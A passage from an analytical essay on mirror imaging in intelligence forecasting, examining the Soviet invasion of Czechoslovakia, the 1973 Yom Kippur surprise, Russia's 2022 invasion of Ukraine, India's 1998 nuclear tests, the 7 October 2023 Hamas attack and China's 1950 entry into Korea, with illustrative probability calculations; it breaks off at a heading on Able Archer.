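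Soviet leaders and Western observers differed over what would happen if Moscow did nothing. According to NATO, Soviet leaders feared that a free press and non-communist politics threatened the party's monopoly of power, that Czechoslovakia might one day leave the Warsaw Pact, and that its example might spread to East Germany, Poland and Soviet Ukraine. Western observers saw much less danger in waiting. They tended to think the Warsaw Pact needed some internal reform to remain stable, according to CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a collection that draws on the work of the agency's historian Donald Steury. On that view, Moscow would lose nothing by waiting and might even benefit.

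This is the best evidence of mirror imaging in 1968, and it's the mistake the analyst made in the worked example by putting the value of waiting at 0. People from countries that had stayed stable while allowing dissent assumed that a Communist government could do the same. The Soviet leaders had no such experience to reassure them. In a despatch that September, the British embassy in Moscow called them "frightened men" who thought the situation crucially dangerous and didn't know how to deal with it.

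The JIC may also have overestimated how much the world's anger would matter to Moscow. On 19 August, according to the CIA collection, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, proposed that President Johnson announce arms control talks on the 21st. On the 20th Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told Johnson that an emergency Politburo meeting probably meant an invasion. "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us," Johnson replied. He was wrong about the meeting, but Moscow did still want the talks. The JIC had treated détente as a reason for Brezhnev not to invade, but he pursued détente and invaded in the same week. The arms talks opened fifteen months later, so if the Politburo had expected Western outrage to pass, it understood Western governments better than the JIC did.

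### What the British reviews found

The JIC held a post-mortem immediately. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the committee had found it very hard to understand the Kremlin's perspective, had judged that the public response would be too damaging for an invasion to be realistic, and had underestimated how far Moscow would go to keep control of its bloc. A separate Ministry of Defence study of how the committee had combined its evidence found that the military activity was so unusual that, taken alone, it would have suggested more than an exercise. Analysts discounted it because they had already decided that the Soviet leaders wouldn't want to invade.

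That second finding supports the earlier account of warnings, in which a low starting estimate also weakens the reports that ought to raise it. But the analysts still needed to consider politics as well as the tanks. By early August the CIA's military analysts were reporting that the Soviet high command had finished preparing and could intervene if the political leadership thought this necessary. The Politburo didn't make its final decision until 17 or 18 August, depending on the account. An analyst who ignored politics would have predicted an invasion in July, before the Politburo had decided to order one.

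For most of the summer, then, the invasion was one of the things that Kent thought nobody could know. "Unlikely" might have been a defensible forecast in June, but it was a poor one by August. The reasons behind it were poor throughout, because they concerned drawbacks that Moscow had already considered.

The Soviet leaders' final decision to invade may have had little to do with what they stood to lose. CIA analysts guessed just after the invasion that a hard-line faction had prevailed, and the Foreign Office historians likewise describe a reluctant Brezhnev whom the KGB frightened with manufactured evidence of Western plots. Williams (1998), in *New sources on the Soviet decision making during the 1968 Czechoslovak Crisis*, uses newly opened Soviet-era archives to argue instead that a fairly united Politburo invaded because it was convinced that Dubček was deceiving it. If Williams is right,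 the committee also needed to know what Dubček had promised in private and whether Brezhnev still believed him. Lacking that information is an ordinary intelligence gap, which a better understanding of Soviet values wouldn't have filled.

### Israel's "concept", 1973

In the war of June 1967 Israel captured Sinai from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria, and both countries vowed to get them back. By 1973 Israeli military intelligence had a rule for judging when they would try, which its analysts called the "concept". According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, it held that Egypt would attack only if it had the air power to take on the Israeli Air Force, and that Syria would attack only if Egypt did. Egypt's air force hadn't improved, so the analysts concluded that neither country was about to go to war.

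The rule seemed to pass a test that spring. Egypt massed troops, and David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, prepared for war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said that war was unlikely, and none came. In the autumn the analysts applied the rule again. On 1 and 3 October Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, gave documents describing Egyptian preparations for war to his superior, but they changed nothing. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports testimony that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. Egypt and Syria attacked together at about two in the afternoon on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year.

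The Israeli government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission (1974) found that until the early morning of 6 October neither the high command nor the political leaders had thought total war was about to begin. It blamed the analysts' attachment to the concept, Zeira's assurance that he could always give good warning, and a habit of explaining Egyptian movements as an exercise. It recommended removing Zeira and Elazar. Military intelligence later set up a devil's advocate office to argue against its own prevailing judgement.

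Long before the war, Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, had abandoned the condition on which the concept rested. In October 1972 he told his generals to prepare to fight with the weapons they had, and he dismissed the war minister, who objected. Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock that suited Israel by crossing the Suez Canal and holding a strip of the far bank. The strip would be only about ten kilometres deep, which would keep his troops under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side. He didn't expect to destroy the Israeli army or retake all of Sinai by force.

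Those missiles gave Egypt another way to deal with the Israeli Air Force. Bombing Israeli airfields would have required aircraft that Egypt didn't have, but a limited war required only keeping Israeli planes away from the crossing. Israel's leaders knew about the missiles. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, observed that Egypt's anti-aircraft weapons had improved and that an Israeli air attack would mean losing planes. But analysts who followed the concept were watching for bombers, so they didn't count better missiles as a step towards war.

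### Was the concept mirror imaging?

The concept's condition about air power came from Cairo, although the analysts' complacent belief that an enemy wouldn't fight a war it was bound to lose looks like a textbook case of mirror imaging. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor Gamal Abdel Nasser, worked in the president's office and spied for Israel. He handed over documents in which Egyptian leaders insisted that they couldn't go to war without long-range aircraft and missiles able to strike deep inside Israel. The analysts had therefore found out what the rival thought, as critics of mirror imaging recommend.

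Egyptian commanders rated the balance in the air much as Israelis did and planned their whole operation around their own weakness, so this was not a case of Israelis attributing their own judgement to Egypt.

The information was out of date. The Agranat Commission allowed that the first half of the concept may once have been correct, but faulted the analysts for not re-examining it as politics and weapons changed. To take invented figures, suppose analysts are 95 per cent sure of a report that a leader won't fight without bombers, and each year there is a one in four chance that he drops the condition without their knowing. After two years they should be only about 53 per cent sure that it still holds (0.95 × 0.75 × 0.75). An analyst who still uses 95 per cent is relying on old information, which is a different error from assuming that the rival reasons as he does.

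The good source may even have made the problem worse. Doubters could attack an assumption that was plainly an Israeli's guess, but Egypt's own documents were harder to dispute. The spring's false alarm also supported the rule, which misled people outside Israel too. The CIA analysts who kept waiting for one more sign in 1973 were partly waiting for the Israelis to react first.

Israeli assumptions do seem to have entered the analysis at two points. According to Keinon, the idea that Israel would easily defeat Egypt and Syria was deeply ingrained in military intelligence. It was then easy to conclude that Sadat had no reason to fight, but that follows only if the purpose of a war is to win it on the battlefield. Sadat thought he could stop well short of victory and still be better off. Israel's experience in 1967, when it opened the war by destroying Egypt's air force on the ground, probably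 mattered too. Israeli officers would readily have believed that Egypt wanted to do the same to Israel, though this is a guess about why the reports were so persuasive.

Israel's leaders could imagine that Sadat might act on some other logic. The subtitle of the Israel State Archives page, "It Isn't Logical, It Shouldn't Happen, But It Might", comes from their discussion of an Egyptian attack. They had seen him suddenly expel his Soviet military advisers that year, and Elazar raised the possibility of a joint attack with Syria, though he thought it unlikely. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* goes further and defends the concept as a flexible working assumption of the kind everyone needs. That may be a fair description of the ministers and generals in December 1972, but it is less convincing for an intelligence branch that reprimanded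 an officer for disagreeing.

Mirror imaging therefore explains why the concept seemed natural, and perhaps why few people asked what Sadat could gain from a limited war. But most of the failure came from holding on to an old report, an error Nicoll would have called perseveration.

### Ukraine, 2022: the same troops and different forecasts

Several allied services watched the Russian build-up around Ukraine and reached different conclusions about the same forces, which allows a comparison that the earlier cases don't. By early 2022 Russia had more than 100,000 troops near the border. The American and British governments warned that it was preparing a large-scale invasion, while French, German and many Ukrainian officials thought an invasion unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February.

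General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, explained the French view to *Le Monde* within about two weeks of the invasion. "The Americans said the Russians were going to attack and they were right," he said, as translated by The National (2022). He added that French intelligence had expected the cost of an invasion to be "monstrous" and believed that Moscow could reach its goals in other ways. By the end of March, the head of French military intelligence was leaving his post.

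The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, gives a fuller account based on interviews with 44 senior officials at NATO and in five countries (*Western Blind Spot*, 2025). *Diplomacy at All Costs* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) presents the French interviews. The officials are anonymous and were explaining an embarrassing mistake some time afterwards, so they had reason to present it as one that any sensible person would have made. Still, their account matches Burkhard's, which he gave before anyone knew how the war would go.

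French and American intelligence largely agreed about the troops. "We have seen exactly the same thing," a senior French diplomat told the interviewers. But French officials differed from the Americans over what the troops were for. A diplomat recalled worrying far more about economic coercion, infiltration or the overthrow of the government in Kyiv from inside, because an all-out invasion seemed "the worst way to go" for Vladimir Putin. A defence official said that Russia could already achieve many of its ambitions by such means. Sweijs and colleagues conclude that French officials could hardly imagine Russia choosing war, and thought Putin would reason as they did.

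As tension rose, French defence officials had tried to check their judgement by running several wargames with civilian experts on Russia and Ukraine. All the experts thought a large-scale invasion very unlikely, because Russia wouldn't be able to install a puppet government in Kyiv. They were right about that, but Russia invaded anyway. Kent's board had made the same mistake over Cuba in 1962, when it correctly foresaw how the Soviet move would end and wrongly inferred that the Soviets wouldn't make it.

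### A forecast that survived new evidence

Until January 2022, one reason the French gave for doubting that Russia would invade Ukraine was that its forces weren't ready for high-intensity war, or were too few to occupy so large a country. That month, new American and British intelligence showed that Russia was assembling the capabilities for a major offensive. The French revised their view of the military odds so much that, one senior officer recalled, they now thought Russia could control all of Ukraine within days.

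The French forecast of what Putin would do barely changed. The same officer said that in February they still thought he would lose too many people and too much money in a war. If the French had been wrong only about Russian strength, they should have corrected their forecast when they saw the new evidence. Russia would lose few soldiers in a war it won within days, so the French must have expected most of the losses to come afterwards, from occupying the country and from the response of other governments.

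France was helping to prepare that response. Jean-Yves Le Drian, the foreign minister, had publicly threatened "massive strategic consequences", and a diplomat said the planned measures could isolate Russia and weaken the regime's hold on power. The French estimate of Putin's costs depended partly on how much he would fear French and allied sanctions. Putin may not have believed the threat, even though French officials knew they meant it.

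The signs are that he didn't. On the eve of the invasion, the former president Dmitry Medvedev told Russia's Security Council that Western states would eventually propose resuming relations, as they had after Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. An article on why Western warnings failed to deter Moscow, *In the early days of the war, one [Russian] official, told me*, quotes his speech. A French diplomat told Sweijs and colleagues that after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Paris concluded that large conventional forces had proved a poor way for Russia to get what it wanted, while Moscow probably concluded that it could go further without much reaction. As in 1968, the analysts were counting on a cost that their own side would impose, and the attacker seems to have expected a smaller one.

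### Sources or assumptions?

The Americans did have better sources on Russian intentions. They told allies that an attack was imminent but wouldn't show how they knew, and the French couldn't confirm it themselves. One French officer said that colleagues suspected the Americans of lying about how precise their intelligence was and of trying to push France into something aggressive. American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had left lasting distrust. French intelligence had also spent years concentrating on terrorism in Africa. Some of its reassurance came from Russian diplomats, who may not have known what Putin was planning.

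Better sources didn't give Washington certainty either. The Intercept (2022), citing current and former officials, reported that the CIA judged in classified assessments in December and January that Putin hadn't yet committed to an invasion. American agencies became convinced only in February that he would go ahead. For most of the winter, the Americans' advantage was that they knew Putin was preparing an invasion and were willing to believe he might launch it.

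A small calculation shows how sources and assumptions can combine. Suppose American officials would say that an invasion was coming in 95 cases out of 100 in which it was. An ally who trusts them thinks they would say so mistakenly in only 5 of 100 cases in which it wasn't. An ally who remembers Iraq puts that at 40. Each may have begun by thinking an invasion nearly irrational, with a 5 per cent chance, or merely costly, with a 30 per cent chance. After hearing the American claim, they should believe the following:

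| Chance of invasion before the claim | After the claim, if the ally trusts it | After the claim, if the ally suspects exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 89 per cent | 50 per cent |

With these figures, correcting either the assumption or the distrust would have brought a sceptical ally to even odds, which is enough to start preparing. An ally with both problems can hear the warning, update correctly and still think war is unlikely. The figures are invented, but the French interviews describe both problems. Paris and Washington differed in both their sources and their assumptions. Access to the American sources might have overcome the French assumption, but the events of January suggest that more evidence about Russian forces could not have.

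Ukrainian doubts about a full-scale invasion are hard to explain by ignorance of Russia. Ukrainian officials told the French that they didn't believe in an invasion on such a scale. A commentary carried by Nordot recalls that on 24 January 2022 a group of Ukrainian military experts dismissed the idea of a campaign to capture most or all of the country, and that many people thought the Russian force too small to take Kyiv or Kharkiv without massive losses. Heuer thought the analysts who knew least about South Africa were the most prone to mirror imaging, but Ukrainians knew Russia far better than Americans did and had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. Their leaders also had reason to avoid a panic, so public statements may understate how worried they were. But the military experts had good grounds, based on troop numbers, for concluding that an invasion would go badly, and they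 took this as evidence that it wouldn't happen.

German intelligence was surprised too. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv for talks on the day of the invasion and had to leave by car. Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of the same service, says in Ukrinform's *All Western intelligence agencies underestimate Ukrainian resistance* that the vast majority of European agencies didn't expect a full-scale invasion with an advance on Kyiv. They may have thought a smaller attack possible, as some French officials did.

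### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The agencies that foresaw the invasion misjudged how the fighting would go. Freytag von Loringhoven says that Western services, including the Americans, underestimated Ukraine's readiness to defend itself and how long the war would last. In early February General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of an invasion. Russian troops failed to take the city and withdrew from the area around it at the end of March.

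French officers projected their own thinking onto Russia more plainly when they forecast how it would fight than when they forecast Putin's decision. One told Sweijs and colleagues that they expected a quick Russian victory because they "thought that the military would use Western doctrines", with huge strikes all over the country followed by the capture of Kyiv. He added that they hadn't understood how strongly Ukrainians would resist.

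Putin seems to have overrated his chances as well. War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* infers that Russian intelligence had encouraged his view that Ukraine was ready to be absorbed. It cites a claim by Christo Grozev, of the investigative group Bellingcat, that Putin dismissed more than 150 intelligence officers in April 2022 for overoptimistic reporting. The evidence for the purge is thin, but the claim fits the small invasion force and the rush for the capital. Moscow had made a similar mistake in 1968. NATO's report says that Soviet leaders expected a prompt change of government in Prague and some popular acceptance of it, and got neither. The misjudgement did Moscow much less harm that time because the Czechoslovak army didn't fight.

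The French wargamers and the Ukrainian military experts judged fairly accurately how hard Ukraine would be to conquer, so they expected no invasion. American officials overestimated Russia's chances, as Putin did, so the invasion may have looked more sensible to them than it was. Their warning rested mainly on intelligence about Russian plans, so it would be unfair to call it luck, but overestimating Russia's chances would have made those plans easier to believe.

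The same error also discouraged France from helping Ukraine before the invasion. A French diplomat said that Paris had sent no weapons partly because it didn't expect the Ukrainians to be able to resist, and partly because it feared giving Putin a pretext. The officer who had expected Western-style strikes said that since the Russians would have no difficulty taking control of Ukraine, "we didn't think about helping them".

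## Assuming a rival wants what we would want: India in 1998 and Hamas in 2023

In the spring of 1998, American analysts thought India's new government would put trade and good relations with the West ahead of the nuclear weapons it had promised its voters. In 2023, Israeli intelligence thought Hamas, the Islamist movement ruling Gaza, would put jobs and calm ahead of its war on Israel. Both were wrong about what the rival wanted most. Mirror imaging explains much of the American mistake, although India's secrecy may have mattered as much. It explains less of the Israeli mistake, because many officers dismissed Hamas's attack plan as beyond its ability.

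### India: a promise in the manifesto

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called it peaceful, and for the next 24 years neither tested again nor declared itself a nuclear power. All the major parties wanted to keep the option of building weapons, but the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, wanted to build them. Outlook India's *We'll Go Nuclear* traces the party's campaign back more than a decade. Its manifestos of 1996 and 1998 both promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". A month before India tested again, the Indian magazine Frontline (1998) called the bomb "an article of faith" for the party. Disarmament Diplomacy's *BJP Manifesto Pledges Openly Pro-Nuclear-Weapons Stance* (1998) reported the pledge to foreign readers before Indians had finished voting.

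The BJP took office in March at the head of a coalition, and its leaders began to sound more relaxed about nuclear weapons. *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons* (Diamond, 1998) quotes the new prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, as saying that India would exercise "all options, including nuclear options", but that there was no time-frame for doing so. His defence minister called for India's first strategic review, which sounded like a long process. A State Department official thought there might be "nothing new" in Indian policy.

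When American officials pressed the point in April, Indian leaders indicated they were unlikely to act hastily, according to Best (1998), *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress. A CIA paper of 13 April, summarized in Richelson (2006), *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, hardly discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. India conducted nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May.

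### "Everybody thinks like us"

CIA director George Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report stayed secret, but he described it at a press conference on 2 June, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces the transcript (FAS, 1998).

Jeremiah said that analysts and policymakers had an "everybody thinks like us" mind-set and had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". They had read its manifesto as they would a Western party's, expecting the winner to drop promises once he saw the size of his problems. They had also asked why anyone would give up economic advantages for a nuclear test. The question was reasonable, because a 1994 American law required sanctions on a country in India's position if it tested.

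Indian leaders wanted the bomb more than the analysts assumed, and would give up more for it. This differs from the French mistake over Ukraine, which was a misjudgement of consequences. Indian leaders had heard the American objections in person, and nothing suggests that they expected a test to go unpunished. Experts had known since 1974 that India could test whenever it chose, so an American who thought of a test as a way to deter Pakistan or China saw a small gain for a large sacrifice. But the BJP wanted to test largely so that India would openly be a nuclear power. Frontline wrote that the party had always seen nuclear weapons as a "currency of power".

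U.S. officials had their own idea of how a country gains international standing. In the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1998) on 15 May, the spokesman James Rubin said that if India thought the tests would help it win a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, it should think again. He contrasted India with Germany and Japan, which were also candidates and were in good standing under the Nonproliferation Treaty. The BJP could have replied that all five permanent members had tested nuclear weapons.

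Analysts could also draw opposite conclusions from the BJP's shaky majority. Best quotes Marshall Bouton, a respected scholar, who wrote after the election that the party had to be cautious to preserve its coalition and was unlikely to antagonize the United States "by going openly nuclear". Jeremiah thought the weakness had made the party hurry. Its previous government, in 1996, had lasted 13 days, so this time it meant to move as fast as a coalition of 14 parties allowed. Jeremiah had the benefit of hindsight, but an analyst could have listed both possibilities in April. Bouton's error also counts somewhat against one of Jeremiah's remedies, bringing in more outside experts.

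### Secrecy, a thin watch and a good record

When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of this was an intelligence failure and how much was India's success at keeping a secret, he answered, "About equal". American satellites had detected India's preparations for a test in 1995, and Washington had used the evidence to protest. India probably learned from this what the satellites could detect. In 1998 it hid its preparations better, and few people in Delhi knew of the plan.

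The Americans weren't looking very hard either. They gave priority to hostile "rogue states", had limited human sources, and regularly assigned one analyst to the task. Jeremiah's team later had ten analysts study the problem for about five days, and they found signs that something might have been going on. But Jeremiah said there had been similar activity through much of the 1990s, so the signs would have been hard to tell from routine at the time.

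Mirror imaging may have contributed to the limited monitoring, because agencies have little reason to move satellites and analysts to look for a test they don't expect. Jeremiah thought they could have looked harder once the BJP came to power. Analysts who took the manifesto seriously might still have missed the date, but they would at least have told the president that a test was likely soon. Jeremiah believed a warning would not have enabled Washington to stop the test.

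The analysts' best defence is that forecasts of Indian restraint had been right before. According to Burr (2013), who edited the declassified documents, State Department intelligence eventually predicted in the 1995 episode that India would not test, and it didn't. Richelson thinks India's earlier retreats may have helped convince analysts that it would hold back again. Jeremiah expected some of them to protest that they had considered the contrary view and reached the conclusion the data had supported for a decade.

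But most of that decade's evidence came from other governments. The prime minister who held back in 1995 was Narasimha Rao of the Congress party, which had never promised voters what the BJP promised. The BJP had run the country for only 13 days, so analysts had almost no evidence of whether it kept its promises in office. They relied partly on India's record and partly, if Jeremiah is right, on their experience of politicians at home.

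They also had India's private reassurances, whose meaning is disputed. Rubin said that senior Indians had promised continued restraint more than a dozen times and had "seriously misled" the United States. The Indian Embassy's *Comments on US Spokesman's statements* (1998) replied that in twenty or more meetings India "never gave any assurances or guarantees". Some of the officials who reassured the Americans may not have known about the tests. They may also have said something as vague as Vajpayee's remark about time-frames, and Americans who expected restraint may have heard a promise of it.

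### What Israel thought Hamas wanted

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies broke through the border fence around Gaza, killed more than 1,200 people and kidnapped 251, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). The Israeli military published its main inquiries into the attack in February 2025. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports their finding that the army had believed 11 days of fighting in May 2021 had hurt Hamas badly enough to deter it from major action.

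The army had also believed that better living conditions in Gaza would reduce Hamas's motivation for war, according to a passage of the report quoted by Israel365 News. Israel gave thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel and let Qatar send money into Gaza. FDD's *‘IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians’* (2025) notes that Israel regarded Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, as a pragmatist.

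In this picture, Hamas resembled an ordinary government, with two million people to look after and reason to want revenue and quiet. The picture also fitted Hamas's behaviour, since it mostly stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. But a movement saving its forces for something bigger would also have stayed out. Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports the inquiry's finding that Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while secretly preparing to breach Israel's defences.

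According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Hamas came close to carrying out its plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and Israeli intelligence noticed neither occasion. The lack of an attack each spring looked like another success for deterrence to anyone who didn't know how close Hamas had come.

### The plan Israel already had

Israel obtained an outline of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018. The Shin Bet, its domestic security agency, did not consider it a realistic threat, according to Michigan Public (2025). In May 2022 Military Intelligence got a detailed version, which Israelis called Jericho Wall. The plan was to overrun the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, and attack nearby towns and bases.

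Ynetnews, drawing on testimony to a later review, reports that most senior officers who discussed Hamas's plan took it as a guide to the kind of force Hamas wanted to build. The Operations Directorate held two discussions of the plan in 2022. Southern Command's most extreme scenario involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, far fewer than in Hamas's plan. Ynetnews also reports that some officers who read the new version were not told that Israel had found its core four years earlier, and that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the plan after the attack.

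Two or three junior intelligence officers thought Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, a sergeant known as V., wrote in an email quoted by IDA, an American research institute, that Hamas forces had practised it and that Hamas was "determined in its intentions". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer told her it was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she tried again at the end of September 2023, he put off discussing it until after the Sukkot holiday, and Hamas attacked the morning after the holiday ended.

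### Was it mirror imaging?

Israeli officers believed that Hamas couldn't invade, was afraid to, and didn't want to. Only the last of these beliefs is an error about Hamas's goals. "Imaginary" and "unrealistic" sound more like judgments of its ability, as does Southern Command's small scenario. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) lists contempt for the enemy among the patterns that Israel repeated from 1973. Such contempt is ethnocentrism rather than mirror imaging.

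But holding one belief made it easier to discount evidence against another. Evidence that Hamas was training for an invasion should have alarmed people who doubted it could carry one out, but it was less alarming if they also thought Sinwar preferred work permits to war. Red teams that the army set up shortly before the attack largely agreed that he was being pragmatic.

The later reviews support the broad charge that Israel misunderstood Hamas, but they don't show that it did so by projecting its own wishes onto Hamas. In November 2025 a committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, named six causes, beginning with a "conceptual failure" to see the threat as it was. The committee said the army had not lacked information, Israel National News reported. Roni Numa, the retired general who is investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall, said in July 2026 that "we did not understand Hamas",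 according to the same outlet. He had been shocked to find units that thought they could replace Arabic specialists with speech-to-text software, which doesn't interpret a speaker's intentions.

There is also evidence that at least one person in Hamas shared the supposedly Israeli way of thinking. Raad Saad, who developed the plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down, Ynetnews reports. He lost his post over his disagreements with Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, the military commander. Gromyko had given Khrushchev a similar warning in 1962. An analyst who knew Saad's opinion and mistook it for Hamas's would have predicted that Hamas would not attack, without assuming that it reasoned as he did.

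Unlike the army, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had judged that Hamas was not deterred, according to Bergman and Robovitch (2026), whose Hebrew investigation for Ynet disputes a 55-page account by the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. They also write that the invasion plan did reach Netanyahu. What ministers believed is still politically disputed. The military inquiries didn't cover the government, and the High Court halted the state comptroller's investigation in December 2025, as JNS's *After comptroller's Oct 7 probe, Netanyahu calls for national inquiry* reports.

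### When a rival says what it wants

Hamas had never hidden its general aim. Its 1988 charter called for Israel's destruction. In a 2017 document, it accepted a Palestinian state on the pre-1967 lines as an interim arrangement, but refused to recognize Israel or give up its claim to the rest of the land. In December 2022, Sinwar told a rally in Gaza that Hamas would come at Israel in a flood of rockets and soldiers.

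Analysts are often right to discount public rhetoric, because leaders say such things all the time. Anyone who took the Hamas charter as a forecast would have predicted an invasion every year for 35 years. Its text was the same in years of war and years of truce, so it couldn't help anyone tell which was coming. The BJP's manifesto had a similar weakness, since the party had made the same promise in 1996 and had not carried out a test.

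How far to discount a promise depends on how much more likely people are to make it if they mean it than if they don't. Every major Indian party promised to keep the nuclear option open, so that promise didn't help predict which would test. The BJP differed by pledging to use the option. Suppose that 90 per cent of governments about to test would have made such a pledge, and 30 per cent of those not about to test. A government about to test is then three times as likely to have made the pledge as one that is not. An analyst who began with a 10 per cent chance of a test, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 3 to 9, which is 25 per cent.

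An analyst who put the chance of an Indian nuclear test at 25 per cent should still have forecast that India wouldn't test. But that chance would have justified assigning more than one analyst, and a similar chance of an invasion from Gaza would have justified more troops on the border. It is much easier to defend forecasting that a threat won't materialise than failing to prepare for it.

Dismissing Jericho Wall needs a different defence, because the plan was a secret document written for Hamas's own use. The best defence is that armies write plans they never use, as the United States did in 1930 when it planned for war with Britain. But Hamas had also rehearsed seizing bases and communities. Rehearsals can be part of building a force, so they didn't prove that an attack was coming, but they made the judgement "completely imaginary" hard to defend.

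The analysts were also selective about which statements they doubted. The Americans doubted what the BJP had promised its voters but believed what Indian officials told a foreign government that could punish them. The Israelis made little of Sinwar's threats but found Hamas's interest in a ceasefire credible. The reassuring statements were as easy to make as the ones the analysts dismissed, and the speakers had an obvious reason to make them. In both cases the analysts believed the statements that matched what they themselves would have wanted in the rival's place, which is better evidence of mirror imaging than ignoring a threat would be on its own.

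## Assuming a rival sees us as we see ourselves: 1950, 1983 and 2003

In October 1950 American leaders knew they had no plans to attack China and assumed the Chinese knew it too. A government that makes this assumption has trouble recognizing a rival's fear, because it sees nothing for the rival to be afraid of and concludes that the rival is being aggressive or bluffing. The Korean case is fairly clear, but historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were in 1983. Before the Iraq war of 2003, Washington and Saddam Hussein each overestimated how much the other understood.

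### Why our own aims look obvious

In *Deterrence and Perception* (Winter 1982–83), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders know other governments are hard to read but think their own intentions are clear, especially when they don't want to expand. They therefore rarely check how they look to the other side. This is a serious mistake, because a threat or a reassurance works only if the rival takes it as intended.

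Mirror imaging can also mislead a government about its friends. In 1907–08 Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to help by restraining the Japanese. British officials instead thought Roosevelt needed restraining, and they became less willing to help him.

A rival can also think a country is weaker than it is, as Khrushchev did in 1962. Jervis gives the example of 1941, when many Japanese leaders expected the Americans to fight a limited war and then settle. American leaders didn't try to correct this belief because it would have struck them as absurd. Taking it seriously would have meant admitting that their past conduct might look like a willingness to accept a dishonourable peace.

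A rival that overestimates how dangerous we are will see less value in waiting. Jervis observes that a government trying to deter a rival usually assumes the rival is tempted by gains, when the rival may be trying to avoid a loss. Suppose the rival sees a 40 per cent chance that we will attack if it does nothing, and rates being attacked at −150 and being left alone at 0. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × (−150) = −60 to the rival, so it prefers a war that it rates at −40. Our analyst knows that his government plans no attack, so he assumes that waiting is worth 0 to the rival and sees no reason for it to fight.

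He may then recommend threats. If the threats lower the value the rival places on war to −50, it will still fight. If they also persuade the rival that we are 50 per cent likely to attack, the value of waiting falls to −75, and war's advantage over waiting grows from 20 points to 25.

### Korea: the advance to the Yalu

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. By October an American-led United Nations force had driven the invaders back and was advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu River, the border with China.

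In 1950, the Joint Intelligence Committee concluded that China would not join the Korean War. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the committee relied on its reading of the Communist leadership rather than on intelligence, and thought the Chinese would not risk war with the UN. When it reviewed its record the following year, the committee blamed the mistake on having even less intelligence about China than about the Soviet Union, and on not yet understanding how China's leaders thought.

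On 12 October the CIA also judged Chinese intervention improbable in 1950 unless Moscow had decided on a global war. One of its reasons was that the best time to intervene had been the summer, when the UN force was pinned into a corner of the peninsula. That reasoning makes sense if China's aim was to help the North conquer the South, but if China wanted to keep American troops away from its border, it had no need to fight until they approached it.

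In the early hours of 3 October 1950, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. Officials in Washington distrusted the ambassador, and many thought the message was a bluff. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had already said in a broadcast that it would be "sheer madness" for China to enter the war. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu on 19 October.

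China's leaders saw the advance differently. When the war began, President Truman had sent the Seventh Fleet to the strait between China and Taiwan, where the losers of China's civil war had taken refuge. Truman presented this as a way to stop the fighting from spreading, but Mao Zedong saw it as American intervention in a war he had nearly won. Japan had ruled Korea before it seized Manchuria in 1931, and Manchuria now held much of China's heavy industry. Washington had also first said that it aimed to restore the old dividing line in Korea, but within four months it was trying to unite the country, so Chinese officials had little reason to trust its assurances about the Yalu.

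Jervis considers the case especially striking because the Americans did not even realize that China feared an attack. They therefore expected deterrence to work, and never seriously weighed the harm of a war with China against the disadvantages of stopping short of the border.

A better understanding of Chinese fear might not have prevented the war. The historian Chen Jian, in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), argued from Chinese sources that Mao also wanted a victory that would raise China's standing and strengthen the revolution at home. If so, halting the American advance might not have satisfied him. But an analyst could have seen that the advance gave Mao a reason to fight without knowing how he ranked these aims.

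### RYAN and Able Archer

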